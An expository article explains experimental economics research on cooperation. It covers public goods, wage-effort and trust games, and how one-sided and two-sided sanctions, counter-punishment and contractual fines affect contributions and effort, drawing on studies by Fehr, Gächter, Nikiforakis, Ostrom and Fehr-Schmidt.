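# Cooperation experiments with one-sided and two-sided sanctions

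## The games, and what makes sanctions one-sided or two-sided

Experimental economists study cooperation by paying people to play simple games in which each player earns most by acting selfishly, but the group earns most if everyone cooperates. Many of these games include sanctions, which are actions that change another player's earnings in response to what that player did. Punishment lowers those earnings and reward raises them, usually at a cost to the player who imposes the sanction. The players are mostly students at separate computers. They don't know who in the room they are playing with, and they take home what they earn.

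Two results have shaped the subject, but they involve different kinds of "sides." *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Gächter, 1997) found strong gains when both employers and workers in a market could respond to each other's behavior. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) found that cooperation declined when group members could punish and the people they punished could punish them back. Nobody in these groups had a role like employer or worker, so the second side was whoever had just lost money to a punisher.

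### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) used a version in which two cooperators earn 1 unit each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 2. A player therefore earns 2 units more by defecting, whatever the partner does (3 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −2), but both players earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

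Bone and colleagues based these payoffs on those in *Winners don't punish* (2008), by Dreber, Rand and colleagues. A player who cooperates pays 1 unit so that the partner gains 2, and a player who defects takes 1 unit from the partner. Dreber and colleagues also let players punish by paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. Their players chose one of the three actions each round, so they could not punish and cooperate in the same round. Bone and colleagues put punishment in a separate step after the first choice, so punishing no longer ruled out cooperating.

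The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. The standard version comes from Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide, at the same moment, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. If player *i* contributes *g*, then

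earnings of player *i* = 20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players).

Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone keeps everything, and with 32 if everyone contributes everything, which puts 80 tokens in the project. A free rider contributes little or nothing and still collects a share.

The third game is an exchange between two players, called an employer and a worker only by analogy. Fehr and Gächter (2000) describe it in detail in *Fairness and Retaliation*. An employer offers a wage *w* and states a desired level of effort. A worker who accepts then chooses an actual effort *e* from 1 to 10. The employer earns 10*e* − *w*, and the worker earns *w* minus the cost of the effort, which is zero at the lowest level and rises with effort. The employer has to pay the wage whatever effort the worker chooses. At a wage of 30, for example, the employer makes a profit of 40 if the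 effort is 7 and a loss of 20 if it is 1. Each session had eight workers and six employers, and each employer could hire only one worker, so two workers always went without a job.

This game had two versions. In the first, only the worker could respond to the other side, by choosing how hard to work after seeing the wage. In the second, the employer could also respond to the worker's effort, by spending tokens to raise or lower the worker's income. Each token spent changed that income by 2.5 tokens.

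### Why a selfish player neither contributes nor punishes

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one more token gets back 0.4 tokens. The player loses 0.6 tokens regardless of what the other three do, even though the group receives 1.6 in total. A player who cares only about their own money therefore contributes nothing.

Adding a punishment stage does not change this outcome among purely selfish players. In this stage, players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Punishing costs money and cannot change contributions already made, so a selfish player does not punish. If everyone knows this, nobody fears punishment, and everyone still contributes nothing.

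Repetition does not help if the players know which round is the last. Selfish players do not contribute or punish in round ten. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they do not contribute or punish then either, and so on back to round one. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. Nikiforakis applied it to a game with a further stage for striking back and reached the same answer, because striking back also costs money. The same logic applies to the wage game. A selfish worker takes the wage and chooses an effort of 1. A selfish employer expects this, offers as little as possible, and never pays to reward or punish.

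This makes the selfish prediction a useful baseline. It is zero cooperation whether the game has no punishment, punishment, or punishment and a reply. If people behave differently in the three cases, at least some of them must be motivated by something other than pure self-interest.

The prediction that nobody will contribute requires that all players are selfish and that they all know it. A selfish player who thinks that even one of the others is ready to punish has a good reason to contribute. Strong reciprocity is a willingness to reward cooperation and punish its absence at a personal cost, even with no future gain. Fehr and Gächter cite a theoretical result by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which a minority of reciprocal players can bring a selfish majority to cooperate, provided that direct punishment is possible. Without punishment, reciprocal players can respond to free riding only by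 ceasing to contribute themselves, so a few selfish players can cause everyone to stop contributing.

The prediction also depends on players knowing which round is the last, and the pairs in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues did not know. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another, for an average of four rounds. Even selfish players can keep cooperating under these conditions, because a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Cooperation in such a game is therefore much weaker evidence against selfishness than cooperation in the last round of a game known to have ten.

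### What punishment costs, and what a reply adds

The fee-to-fine ratio compares what the punisher pays with what the target loses. At 1:3, the punisher spends one token to remove three from the target. Suppose a public goods group uses this ratio, and three players contribute all 20 of their tokens while the fourth contributes none. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20.

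| | Punisher | Each of the other two contributors | Free rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| One player free rides | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributor spends 5 to punish | 19 | 24 | 29 | 96 |
| The free rider spends 5 in reply | 4 | 24 | 24 | 76 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Before any punishment, a free rider earns 44, compared with the 32 they would have earned by contributing. If a contributor spends 5 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 15 and ends up with 29, less than they would have earned by contributing. Spending 4 tokens would have made the two choices equal. The two other contributors spend nothing, but they will benefit just as much as the punisher if the free rider contributes next time.

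If the free rider then spends 5 tokens to retaliate, the punisher falls from 19 tokens to 4. The punisher has now lost 20 tokens instead of 5, and the free rider has also lost 20, including the 5 spent on retaliation. Their losses are therefore 1:1, not the 1:3 the punisher may have expected. The group's total is now 76 tokens, less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed.

The reply does not raise the free rider's own earnings in that round, so a selfish free rider would stop at 29. It matters because contributors may anticipate it, and a person who would happily spend 5 tokens to correct a free rider may well not be willing to spend 20.

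Experiments do not always use a fixed price. In the 2000 public goods experiment, players could assign each other up to ten punishment points, and each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings from the first stage. One point cost 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and so on up to 30 tokens for ten. Casari (2005), in *On the Design of Peer Punishment Experiments*, pointed out that the ratio then varies with what everyone has contributed. (Casari writes it the other way round, as "fine-to-fee".) The first token spent removes 4.4 tokens from a lone free rider, 3.2 from a contributor in a fully cooperative group, 2 from a free rider among free riders, and only 0.8 from a lone contributor among free riders. Later points also cost more. The tenth costs 5 tokens by itself and removes at most 4.4 from the lone free rider.

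Fehr and Gächter reported that the further a player's contribution fell below the group average, the more heavily others punished that player, and they took this as evidence about motives. But people also buy more punishment when it costs less, and under this schedule free riders cost the least to punish. Casari reanalyzed the data and could not separate the two explanations. His criticism is fair but limited. He accepted that the main results held in a later experiment by Fehr and Gächter with a constant ratio, and the criticism does not affect the finding that people will pay to punish.

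### Partners, strangers and hidden identities

A player may punish out of anger or as an investment. If the free rider will be in the same group again, spending 5 tokens on punishment now could bring in more than 5 later. Experimenters try to tell these motives apart by controlling who plays with whom.

Under partner matching, the same four people stay together for all rounds. Under stranger matching, the computer forms new groups each round. Fehr and Gächter generally used 24 people per session, so a player had a 1 in 1,771 chance of drawing the same three companions in the next round, and about a 36 percent chance of meeting at least one of them again. Nikiforakis had only 12 people per session, so the chance of meeting at least one again was about two in three. Stranger matching therefore does not rule out repeat encounters, but because play is anonymous, players who meet again do not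 know it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999), the longer working-paper version, also describes a "perfect stranger" treatment in which no two people ever meet twice. Behavior there was not significantly different from behavior under ordinary stranger matching, which is some evidence that repeat encounters did not drive the results.

Under partner matching, experimenters also need to keep players from building reputations. In an earlier experiment by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, the same people managed a shared resource for an unknown number of rounds and could see each other's individual histories. They could build reputations, so both cooperation and punishment could be profitable. To remove that possibility, Fehr and Gächter announced the number of rounds, and in each round they shuffled the order in which the other three players' contributions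 appeared on the screen. A player could see that someone had contributed nothing, but not whether the same person had done so in the previous round. Nikiforakis also prevented such tracking, by giving players new identifying numbers every round.

Shuffling also prevents players from acting on grudges, which may be the more important effect for the dispute over retaliation. A player who lost money in round three cannot identify the person responsible in round four, and can only retaliate at random. Shuffling does not remove the shared interest of a fixed group, so a punisher under partner matching may still hope that the free rider, whoever it is, will contribute more next time.

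### Four questions behind one word

When researchers call a design "symmetric", or "one-sided", they may be referring to any of four features.

*Who may sanction?* Sanctioning is symmetric in this sense if every player can sanction every other on the same terms, and one-sided, or unilateral, if only some can. All four members could punish in Fehr and Gächter's groups. In *Constraining free riding in public goods games*, O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt (2009) studied groups in which only one designated member could punish.

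Counter-punishment is punishment that a punished player directs at the person who punished them. Fehr and Gächter's rounds ended before anyone could counter-punish. Nikiforakis added a third stage in which players could punish only those who had assigned them punishment points. This restriction kept players from saving their first punishment for the last stage, when nobody could retaliate. Repeated games between pairs do not need a special stage, because a punished player can retaliate in the next round.

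Players can differ in their power to punish. Bone and colleagues gave strong players a punishment ratio of 1:4 and weak players 1:1, and had each person play once against their own type and once against the other. Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace gave one group member more punishing power than the other three in *Asymmetric enforcement of cooperation in a social dilemma* (2010). Power can also be unequal when everyone has the same rules. Under the percentage schedule of the 2000 experiment, the first token a contributor spends on punishment takes 4.4 from a lone free rider, while the free rider's first token takes only 2.4 from a contributor.

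Games differ in whether the target of a sanction knows who imposed it. Fehr and Gächter's players learned only the total punishment they had received, while those in Nikiforakis's 2004 experiment saw how many points each of the others had assigned to them. In a two-player game, the target always knows, because there is only one other player.

These features can come apart in almost any combination:

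| Design | Who may sanction | Can the target reply? | Equal power? | Target knows who acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, public goods | All four players | No | Same schedule, unequal effect | No |
| Nikiforakis, with counter-punishment | All four players | Yes, in a third stage | Same schedule, unequal effect | Yes |
| Nikiforakis, one strong player | All four players | No | No | No |
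| Fehr and colleagues, both sides respond | Worker through effort, employer through reward or punishment | No, the employer moves last | Different means | Yes |
| Dreber and colleagues | Both players | Yes, in the next round | Yes | Yes |
| Bone and colleagues, unequal pairs | Both players | Yes, in the next round | No | Yes |

The terminology is not standardized, and the same design can have two accurate labels. In 2004 Nikiforakis called Fehr and Gächter's design "one-sided" because the target could not retaliate. The 2010 paper calls it "symmetric" because all players had the same punishing power.

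The wage experiment also used one-sided punishment in Nikiforakis's 2004 sense, because the employer rewarded or punished last and the worker could not respond. It is easy to misclassify as two-sided because both sides of the market could respond to each other. The two experiments therefore do not directly contradict each other. Fehr and colleagues let each side respond to how the other had behaved in the exchange, whereas Nikiforakis let people respond to having been punished. Nikiforakis's stated reason for testing this was that punishers outside the laboratory often cannot rule out retaliation, as in the vendettas of Italy and the revived blood feuds of Albania.

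## The case for letting both sides of an exchange respond

An employment contract can fix a wage, but it can rarely specify everything that good work involves. Fehr and colleagues asked whether reciprocity could fill that gap, and whether it would work better if employers could respond to workers as well as workers to employers. When both sides could respond, they found "robust and powerful reciprocity effects" and large gains in joint earnings. When only one side could respond, the effect depended on how the contract arranged pay.

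The abstract of their 1997 article gives these results in words. The percentages come from Fehr and Gächter's 2000 survey, which describes the same experiment and reaches the same conclusion.

### When only workers could respond

In the first version of the wage game, employers could request effort but not enforce it. Everyone knew there were more workers than jobs. A selfish worker would have taken almost any wage, so employers did not need to be generous to fill a job.

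Many employers were generous anyway. The average contract requested an effort of 7 on the ten-point scale and would have given a worker who complied 44 percent of the pair's joint earnings. Workers repaid some of this generosity with an average effort of 4.4, far above the selfish choice of 1 but well short of the request. They shirked, or supplied less effort than requested, in 83 percent of cases and met the request exactly in 14 percent.

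Workers who shirked still did more than the minimum in 74 percent of cases, so only about 22 percent of all choices matched the selfish prediction. This is similar to other one-shot experiments in the survey, in which 20 to 30 percent of people behaved completely selfishly and 40 to 66 percent reciprocated.

Employers bore the risk of low effort. If the averages are treated as one typical contract, the 44 percent share implies a wage of at least 31 tokens. An employer paying that much would earn up to 39 tokens if the worker supplied an effort of 7, but at most 13 at the actual average of 4.4, and would lose at least 21 if the worker did the minimum. An employer who paid nothing and received minimum effort would earn 10, so on this rough calculation paying generous wages brought employers little or no extra profit.

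### When employers could reward and punish

In the second version, employers could also pay to raise or lower a worker's income after seeing the worker's effort, and each unit they spent changed that income by 2.5 units. Fehr and Gächter (1998), in *Reciprocity and economics*, point out that the players were anonymous strangers who could not build reputations, so an employer could not benefit later from being known as strict or generous.

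| Worker's effort | Only workers could respond | Employers could also reward or punish |
|---|---|---|
| Less than requested | 83% | 26% |
| Exactly as requested | 14% | 36% |
| More than requested | 3% | 38% |

When workers shirked, employers punished them 68 percent of the time. Employers rewarded 70 percent of the workers who did more than requested and 41 percent of those who did exactly as requested. Shirking fell even though employers requested slightly more on average than before. Joint earnings rose by 40 percent, even after subtracting the earnings lost to punishment.

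These rates imply that employers punished shirking in about 18 percent of all contracts and rewarded good work in about 41 percent. The greater frequency of rewards does not show that they were the main cause of the higher effort, because employers rarely need to punish when the threat of punishment deters shirking.

The 40 percent figure may also include gains that didn't come from higher effort. An employer who spends 4 tokens on a reward gives the worker 10, so the pair gains 6 tokens without anyone having worked harder. Spending 4 tokens on punishment costs the pair 14. Fehr and Gächter justify the exchange rate for rewards by suggesting that an extra token may be worth more to a worker than to an employer. They attribute the increase in joint earnings to higher effort, which surely explains much of it, since shirking fell from 83 to 26 percent. But if their total counts rewards at their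 full value to the worker, some of the gain comes from the exchange rate.

### Why selfish players behave well

As in the public goods game, enough reciprocal players can give selfish ones a financial reason to cooperate. Suppose that the worker can either comply with the request or do the minimum, which costs nothing. Complying pays if

cost of the requested effort < (chance of punishment for shirking × loss from it) + (chance of reward for complying × gain from it).

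Suppose also that employers spend 5 tokens whenever they reward or punish, which changes the worker's income by 12.5. At the rates in the experiment, the right-hand side is 0.68 × 12.5 + 0.41 × 12.5, or about 13.6 tokens. A selfish worker who guessed these rates correctly would supply the requested effort whenever it cost less than that, even though about a third of employers let shirking go unpunished.

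Similarly, an employer who cares only about profit should offer a good wage if enough workers repay it with effort. The survey describes a market experiment by Fehr and Armin Falk that illustrates this. Eight firms and twelve workers bid over wages, and either side could propose a wage at any time. Taking a job cost a worker 20 tokens, so competition among workers should have pushed wages down to about 20.

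When the experimenter fixed the level of effort, wages ended up close to 20. When workers chose their own effort, employers were very reluctant to accept the low bids workers kept making, and wages moved even further above 20 from the fourth round on. High wages raised effort enough to increase profits.

Both markets presumably contained a similar mix of people, but fair-minded workers had different options in each. When effort was fixed, a worker who resented a low wage could only refuse it, and some selfish worker would take the job instead. When workers chose their own effort, the same worker could accept the job and do very little. Reciprocal people shaped the outcome only where they could respond effectively, which is the best argument for letting more people do so.

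The stakes do not seem to matter much. Fehr and Elena Tougareva ran similar exchanges in Moscow, where players earned about ten weeks' income in two hours. Fehr and Gächter report that cutting the stakes to a tenth made no detectable difference to how often or how strongly people reciprocated.

### What the comparison leaves open

Employers gained the power to reward and the power to punish at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Employers punished shirking and rewarded extra effort at almost the same rate, showing little sign of the emerging consensus, mentioned by Fehr and Gächter, that people are more willing to punish harm than to reward kindness. Either power alone might have produced most of the improvement.

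The order of moves matters more for the wider dispute. Each side could respond only once and the employer went last, so the experiment provides no evidence about what happens when people can respond to a punishment. A real employee who unfairly loses a bonus can respond by slowing down, complaining or quitting.

Responding also had different costs for the two sides. Workers gave up money when they repaid a good wage with high effort, but saved money when they answered a bad wage with low effort. Employers paid for any response. Their punishments are therefore clearer evidence of reciprocity than workers' low effort, which could come from either resentment or simple selfishness.

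Workers could respond in both versions, and the only change was that employers gained a sanction. One could also read the experiment as a case for giving employers the last word, with no special benefit from letting both sides respond. If so, other sanctions that employers control should work about as well.

### Fines written into the contract

In *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd out Voluntary Cooperation?*, Fehr and Gächter tested one such sanction. They began with the version of the wage game in which only workers could respond. In a second treatment, they let employers write a fine into the contract. A worker who shirked had a one-in-three chance of being caught and, if caught, paid the fine to the employer. The instructions used neutral terms such as "price deduction" so that the wording would not seem hostile.

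On average, a fine of *f* tokens costs a shirking worker *f*/3. A worker who cares only about their own average earnings will therefore supply extra effort only if it costs less than that. The experimenters capped the fine at the level that would make such a worker choose an effort of 4. In the 1997 experiment, workers had supplied 4.4 on average with no fine. If the fear of a fine simply added to workers' goodwill, average effort should have risen well above that of workers who faced no fine.

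Effort fell when fines were introduced. Without fines, effort rose steeply with the generosity of the offer, which the experimenters measured as the wage minus the cost of the requested effort. With fines, effort was lower at every level of generosity except the lowest. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a material incentive displaces voluntary cooperation.

Total earnings fell too, but employers' profits rose. Most employers threatened the largest fine allowed and offered lower wages, and they saved more on wages than they lost through lower effort. The wage savings only moved money from workers to employers, while the lost effort reduced their combined earnings. Fehr and Gächter note that employers preferred the incentive contracts even though these were less efficient. A party that holds a sanction alone may therefore keep using it even when it lowers total earnings, as long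 as its own earnings rise.

These fines also best illustrate the 1997 finding that one-sided response depends on the pay scheme. Fehr and Gächter's 1998 article combines data from the 1997 experiment and a companion study, in which the largest fine was weaker. On the ten-point scale, it would have moved a selfish worker only from 1 to 2. Average effort with this fine was lower at every level of generosity, including the lowest. One plausible reading is that a stingy offer leaves little goodwill to destroy, so a large enough fine can help there. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, and nobody varied only the size of the fine.

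Fines fixed in advance differ from the rewards and punishments used in 1997 in several ways. The employer gained money from the fines but had to pay to reward or punish. The fines also depended partly on luck and included no reward. They were set before the worker chose an effort, so a worker who resented the threat could respond by working less. In 1997 the worker had already acted when the employer punished.

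### A threatened fine between two strangers

In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) removed two of these differences by using a fine that brought no money to the person who threatened it and did not depend on luck. They recruited 238 students in a lunch room at the University of Bonn and had each pair play once, anonymously.

An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send any amount to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled it. The investor also stated how much the trustee should send back, and the trustee then chose how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who expects this sends nothing, and both keep 10. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns 20 of the resulting 30, both end up with 20.

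In one condition, investors could not sanction trustees. In the other, they could threaten in advance to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the requested amount. Trustees knew when an investor had chosen not to make this threat.

| Averages | No fine available | Investor threatened the fine | Investor declined to threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
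| Amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Trustee's earnings | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Investors who threatened the fine earned 9.2 units on average, less than the 10 they would have had by staying out of the exchange. Investors who declined to use the fine did best, and so did their trustees.

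Investors who made no threat also sent more money, which might explain why they got more back. Fehr and Rockenbach therefore compared trustees while holding constant the amounts sent and requested, and found that the threat still reduced returns by about 4.6 units. The comparison is fairly convincing because an anonymous trustee knew little else about the investor. But part of that gap reflects gratitude to investors who could have made a threat and chose not to. The condition without a fine helps separate the two reactions. Trustees there returned 40.6 percent of the tripled amount, about 10 percentage points more than under a threat and 7 points less than when the investor had declined to make one.

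Merely having the fine available did little harm. Across the 45 pairs with the option, trustees returned an average of about 8.2 units, compared with 7.8 where no fine existed, and pairs jointly earned about 33.5, compared with 33.1. Gains in pairs whose investor chose not to threaten a fine roughly offset the losses in pairs whose investor did.

The fine was also small compared with what investors requested. A selfish trustee will return up to 4 units to avoid a fine of 4, but investors who threatened the fine requested about 14 on average. A selfish trustee does better to return nothing and pay the fine than to meet that request, and a third of the trustees under threat did return nothing. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a threat too weak to enforce the request, and a fine of 15 might have produced quite different behavior.

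The effect of a threat depended heavily on how much the investor asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount leaves both players with equal earnings, so Fehr and Rockenbach treated any higher request as an attempt to come out ahead. When investors asked for two-thirds or less, trustees returned 35.2 percent under a threat and 43 percent when the investor had declined to threaten, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When investors asked for more, trustees returned 22 percent under a threat and 60.1 percent when the investor had declined to make one. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that people resist sanctions they see as serving greed and tolerate those they see as fair. They gave the same explanation for why punishing free riders can raise cooperation in public goods games, where the punisher pays and the whole group benefits.

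Fehr and Rockenbach also ran a second experiment, with 50 new pairs, to test whether investors had failed to foresee the damage. They first showed investors how earlier trustees had behaved with and without the threat. Thirty-four of the 50 investors still chose to threaten the fine, almost the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach took this as a sign that investors wanted cheats to suffer, even at their own expense. That would be another case of strong reciprocity, but one that left the people who acted on it poorer.

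The trust game results weaken the idea that any sanction works if the stronger party controls it, but they don't show which feature made the employers' sanctions of 1997 successful. Those employers could reward as well as punish, they paid to do either, and they judged the effort after seeing it. Fehr and Gächter suspected that rewards might leave voluntary cooperation intact or even strengthen it. They also cited an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which explicit incentives did no damage, so incentives can crowd out voluntary cooperation but don't always do so.

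Later work suggests that any such damage can last. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments with wage-and-effort exchanges of this kind. Incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the experimenters removed the incentives. This also happened when employers and workers dealt with each other repeatedly, although repeated dealings otherwise led to much more effort than one-time encounters.

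## The case that group members can discipline one another

Employers in the wage game could enforce effort because of their role, but villagers who share a well have no employer. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) argued that people who share fisheries, forests, grazing land or irrigation systems often make commitments that hold without outside help, although political theorists had often assumed that such promises needed an outside authority to enforce them. In an earlier version of the paper, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991) described how these users watch one another and sanction those who break their word. The experiments compared communication alone (the covenant), sanctions alone (the sword), and the two together.

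Players in those experiments could build reputations, so punishing others might have benefited them later. Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether group members would still punish one another when they had nothing to gain from it.

### The same people with and without punishment

In early 1996, Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students at the University of Zurich from many fields other than economics. Each student played ten rounds of the public goods game with a punishment stage and ten without. The order varied between sessions, and nobody knew about the second ten rounds until the first ten were over. Seventy-two students played as strangers, and 40 played as partners in ten fixed groups.

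| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round without punishment, 75 percent of strangers and 53 percent of partners contributed nothing. With punishment, partners contributed about 90 percent of their tokens in the last round, and 82.5 percent of partners contributed everything. All ten partner groups contributed more with punishment than without, although two of them never came close to full cooperation. Strangers did not settle on a common level even with punishment. Their most frequent contribution in the last round was 15 tokens, which only 14 percent of them chose.

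Reversing the order of the two conditions helps rule out practice or boredom as the cause. Among strangers who began without punishment, contributions fell to about 2 tokens by round ten, then jumped as soon as players could punish and reached 13 tokens by round twenty. In the sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as the experimenters removed it.

The two conditions also differed in what players could see. Players saw each member's contribution when punishment was possible, but only the group's total when it was not. Some people may contribute more simply because others can see how much they gave, even anonymously, so the table may slightly overstate the effect of punishment itself. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap, given how heavily players punished and how those they punished reacted.

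### What free riding cost

In their survey, Fehr and Gächter illustrate the game with a fixed price of one token for every three removed, but the experiment used the rising price schedule described earlier, and each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings. Because later points cost more, punishment was cheaper when several players shared it. Seven points cost a lone punisher 16 tokens, but three players who assigned three, two and two points paid only 8 in total.

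Partners who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. At that rate, a lone free rider with 44 tokens would lose about 30 and end up with 14, far below the 32 available under full cooperation.

Smaller shortfalls brought smaller punishments. Fehr and Gächter estimated that each token of shortfall brought a partner about 0.42 more punishment points and a stranger about 0.24. At average earnings, those points cost a partner roughly 1.3 tokens and a stranger about 0.65. Since a player saves 0.6 tokens by withholding one, free riding clearly lost money among partners but came close to breaking even among strangers. Casari pointed out that part of this pattern may reflect the low price of punishing free riders, but the pattern deterred free riding whatever its cause.

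The heavier punishment may help explain why partners contributed more than strangers, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The survey also covers the "perfect stranger" version, in which no two players met twice. Free riders there lost about the same share of their income as those among partners, yet contributions only held steady at a fairly high level. Partners also had time to settle on a shared standard, and 57 percent of their contributions were within 2 tokens of the others' average, compared with 26 percent among strangers.

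Punished players usually contributed more in the next round. Partners who were punished after contributing less than everything did so 89 percent of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Strangers did so 78 percent of the time, by an average of 3.8 tokens, even though they were about to join a new group. Fehr and Gächter also looked at committed free riders, the people who had contributed nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. These free riders made up 20 percent of partners and 53 percent of strangers, and they contributed 10 to 12 tokens more when others could punish them.

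### Why call it altruistic?

Unlike partners, perfect strangers could not profit later from a free rider's better behavior, but they still paid to punish when they could. Without punishment, 79 percent of them contributed nothing in the sixth and final round, according to the survey. In a further experiment with perfect strangers, which Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, cooperation again flourished with punishment and broke down without it.

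They called this behavior altruistic punishment because the punisher pays for it and other people benefit. If a punished free rider contributes 3.8 more tokens in the next round, like the average stranger above, each of the free rider's three new companions gains about 1.5 tokens. The punisher has moved on to another group and gains nothing.

Calling punishment "altruistic" reveals little about the punisher's motives. In their 2000 article, Fehr and Gächter had argued that punishment contradicts economic models of pure altruism, because someone who simply wants others to have more money would never pay to reduce anyone's earnings. The label is compatible with that argument if it describes the effect of the punishment and not the feeling behind it. Players' questionnaire answers pointed to resentment, and the 2002 study likewise attributed punishment to negative emotions toward free riders.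 Elster (2005), reviewing this research program, found in it a provocative experimental basis for the "warm-glow" explanation of altruism, in which people do good because it feels good. A punisher who enjoys punishing gets satisfaction for the money spent, but no payment from the experimenters.

### How a few punishers can move a selfish majority

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), worked out when a minority of such people is enough. They assumed that some players dislike unequal earnings, and wrote a player's satisfaction as

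own earnings − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

Both averages include all the other players, with those who are not ahead counted as zero in one and those who are not behind counted as zero in the other. A selfish player has α = β = 0. Players who are not selfish mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so their α is at least as large as their β.

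A player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed. Without punishment, the only possible compensation is a smaller lead over the others, which is worth at most β. A player will therefore contribute only if β is at least 0.6 and the others contribute too. In a group of four, one player with a lower β is enough to bring everyone's contributions to zero, because the others would rather contribute nothing than fall behind a free rider.

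Punishment gives the people who hate falling behind another way to respond. Let *c* be the cost of removing one token from someone else. Fehr and Schmidt showed that everyone can contribute fully in equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing course alone, if the group includes enough "conditionally cooperative enforcers". These players have a β of at least 0.6, so they are content to contribute when others do. They also need an α high enough to make their threat credible. With *m* enforcers in a group of *n*, the condition is

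*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*m* − 1)(α + β)].

All the other players can be completely selfish. For a single enforcer in a group of four, the condition becomes *c* < α / [3(1 + α)]. If removing a token costs 0.2 tokens, the enforcer's α must be above 1.5. In the earlier example, the lone free rider has 44 tokens and each contributor has 24. The enforcer spends 5 tokens to remove 25 from the free rider, which leaves both of them with 19. A selfish player who expects this punishment will contribute and earn 32.

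Whether an enforcer punishes depends heavily on the price. An enforcer who pays *c* to remove one token closes the gap with the free rider by 1 − *c*, but falls behind each of the two other contributors by *c*. At a ratio of 1:3, these effects cancel out, and no single enforcer will punish, however strongly they dislike inequality. If β is 0.6, it would take two enforcers with an α above 2.4, or three with an α above 0.9.

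Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would fall as punishment became more expensive. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes an experiment that fits this prediction, with successive generations of players in groups of ten. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent, but when it cost 5 cents they fell to a fairly low level after nine generations.

To see how often groups would contain enough enforcers, Fehr and Schmidt estimated α and β from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. They estimated that 61.1 percent of randomly formed groups of four would meet their conditions, which they considered roughly consistent with what Fehr and Gächter had found. The estimate is fragile because Fehr and Schmidt assigned a β of exactly 0.6, the lowest value that qualifies, to the 40 percent of people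 who most disliked being ahead. If that figure were 0.59, there would be no enforcers.

Even when the conditions are met, the same group can end up in an equilibrium where nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt argued that players would tend toward full contribution because it treats everyone equally and earns the most, but they acknowledged that their theory could not explain how behavior changes from round to round.

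Later experiments cast more doubt on the model's assumed motive than on its conclusion. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, studied cases in which punishment could not change the difference between the punisher's earnings and the target's. People who dislike only inequality should not punish in these cases. Cooperators spent even more on punishment, which suggests that they wanted to retaliate against free riders, not only to reduce the difference in earnings. Defectors also punished cooperators, but stopped when this could no longer improve their relative position. A selfish player still has reason to fear punishment by cooperators, whether they act from anger or a dislike of inequality.

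### Self-government through mutual discipline

Supporters of this view attribute the cooperation and the punishment to strong reciprocity. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, argued that many people have this disposition and that it can produce almost universal cooperation. Ostrom's research on shared resources is consistent with this view. According to the background paper for her Nobel Prize (2009), people in field studies and laboratory experiments seem more willing to punish defectors than self-interest would predict.

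On this account, group members are well placed to govern themselves because they can see what the others do and enough of them care to act on it. Families, neighborhoods and workplaces run mostly on informal norms, and Fehr and Gächter suggest that enforcing such norms may be the most important function of reciprocity. They also accept that norms can be harmful, as when workers have used social pressure against "rate busters", colleagues who produce more than the group considers proper. Punishment also depends on the group's norm in the model of team production by Carpenter and co-authors (2009), where members punish shirkers only once contributing has become a norm.

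Cooperating and punishing may not come from the same disposition. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, sorted people by whether they tended to return others' cooperation, then gave them the chance to punish. Those inclined to free ride punished too. A group may therefore have more potential punishers than cooperators, but this helps only if they punish free riders rather than cooperators.

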